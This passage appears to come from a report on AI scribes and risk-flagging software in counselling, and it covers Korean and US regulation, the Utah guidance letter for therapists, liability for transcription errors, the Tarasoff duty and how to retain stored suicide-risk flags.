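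The counselling data that Yang and Ha examined came from South Korea, where a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026. The Act treats certain uses in healthcare and medical devices as "high-impact" and requires the businesses responsible to manage risks and provide for human oversight. Whether a counselling tool counts as high-impact depends on how it is used. The audit trail and documented reviews in Yang and Ha's framework would help a service show that oversight took place, but following the framework would not by itself satisfy the law.

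### What professional guidance asks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) is a guidance letter written for that office and the state's licensing division. The Kansas board that regulates counsellors and psychologists also hosts the letter on its website. The letter is advice rather than law, but a disciplinary board or court could use it as evidence of what a careful therapist does.

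Under the letter, competence includes knowing how often a tool makes mistakes and in what circumstances. A therapist should also find out which groups of clients the tool suits, ask the vendor for this information if it is not public, and keep up with software updates. Few therapists could meet this standard today, because vendors seldom publish error rates for real counselling sessions.

The letter distinguishes consent from disclosure. Therapists should get consent before they record or transcribe a session. If they use AI to write part of a note without recording anything, they should tell the client, who may object. If the client objects and the therapist cannot or will not work without the tool, the therapist should make a reasonable effort to find the client another therapist who will. When a client withdraws consent, the therapist should promptly stop using the tool and explain that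 the vendor may still hold data it already received. Therapists should also sign a data-protection contract with the vendor, because a vendor's "HIPAA certification" does not replace one.

Therapists should review all AI-written text about a client before adding it to the record, sharing it with another provider, or using it to decide on a diagnosis or treatment. This would rule out filing low-risk notes automatically. For risk assessment, the letter warns that the software can misinterpret metaphor, irony and cultural background, and that therapists should not uncritically trust its output over their own judgement.

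The letter also recommends that therapists label AI-written text in the record. If a court later obtains the file, the labels will show readers that the model may have invented a strange sentence. Labelling a whole note as AI-assisted is easy, but it doesn't show which sentences the counsellor wrote or corrected. Keeping the original draft alongside the signed note would show this, but it would also preserve every error she removed. The letter itself discloses the use of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, with human review of the results.

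The American Psychological Association, which commented on the letter, published its own ethical guidance on AI in 2025. The guidance covers much the same duties, including informed consent, checking for accuracy and keeping a human professional in charge.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a scribe drops the "not" from "I'm not safe at home", and the counsellor signs the note. A colleague who takes over the case relies on the note and does not ask about the client's partner, who later injures her.

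The counsellor is the easiest person to discipline, since Illinois, Colorado and Nevada all make the professional responsible for the output or its review. To win compensation for negligence, however, the client would generally have to show that the counsellor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent counsellor and that this caused the injury. A careless signature on a note that nobody used might therefore lead to discipline but not damages. In this example, the new counsellor may share the blame, because she would often be expected to ask about safety herself.

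An employer is usually liable for the negligence of its staff at work. It may also be directly at fault if it bought the AI scribe without testing it or gave the counsellor no real chance to check the note. Illinois can fine organisations as well as individuals. A self-employed therapist makes these choices herself, so she also carries the employer's share of the risk.

The supplier's liability depends largely on its contract and on consumer and product law. A service should look for clauses that limit what the supplier must pay or make the customer responsible for all errors. It should also make sure it can obtain the logs and version number, since without them it may be unable to prove that the software dropped a word.

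Colorado's law is unusual in mentioning software defects. It states that nothing in "this section" makes a therapist liable for failures attributable to the software's developer or deployer. But that section covers misleading claims about AI therapy, and the duty to review output is in a different section, so a therapist who signed a false note could not safely rely on the clause. The clause may also be a problem for a clinic if choosing and running the scribe makes the clinic a "deployer".

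In the Utah letter's broader view, healthcare organisations, providers and suppliers share the responsibility. Sharing it suits errors that no single counsellor can detect, such as a model's use of milder words for women than for men.

### A flag in the file

A stored flag could become evidence against the service if it was correct and nobody acted on it, and a false one could harm the client if it is passed to another clinic or used in a custody dispute. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions a month, the system raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so the service would accumulate 216 correct flags and 1,176 false ones over a year.

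The best-known case on a therapist's duty to act when a patient may harm someone else is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once the therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

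The *Tarasoff* duty extends to dangers a therapist "should have determined", which makes software flags relevant. A counsellor who missed a threat might argue that any competent colleague could have missed it too, but that is harder to argue if the software had quoted the threat to her the same evening. This suggests why a lawyer would ask for the flags. *Tarasoff* does not establish that ignoring a flag is negligent, because the case concerned violence against another person rather than suicide, and American states have since adopted different rules.

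A flag is also likely to look more convincing after a client's death than it did at the time. The family's lawyer will show the court one correct flag, which the counsellor saw among many false ones. The service can prove this only if it has kept the false flags. A complete log may therefore help the counsellor's defence, although it also preserves unfounded flags about other clients.

A short record of what happened after a flag is the most useful protection for both client and counsellor. An entry that reads only "Suicide risk: 1" could worry any later reader. "The software flagged 'my brother will kill me'; the client was joking about being late, and I have no concern" does much less damage. If the flag was correct, the entry should show who assessed the client, when, and what they decided. If the counsellor chose not to call, her reason will be far more believable if she wrote it down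 that day.

Keeping flags in a separate audit log, as suggested earlier, would hide false flags from most colleagues and insurers, but a court can often order a service to produce documents wherever it keeps them. The service could also delete flags after a period set in advance. It would have to apply that period to correct and false flags alike, and suspend deletion as soon as a complaint or lawsuit seemed likely, because deleting a warning after a client's death could amount to destroying evidence.

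Silent testing needs particular care because the service stores warnings that it deliberately hides from counsellors. If a client harmed herself, her family could ask why nobody had read the warning. The daily check by an outside clinician, suggested earlier, would reduce this danger. The consent form should also tell clients how soon anyone will see a warning, so that nobody who mentions suicide in a recorded session assumes the software has already called for help.
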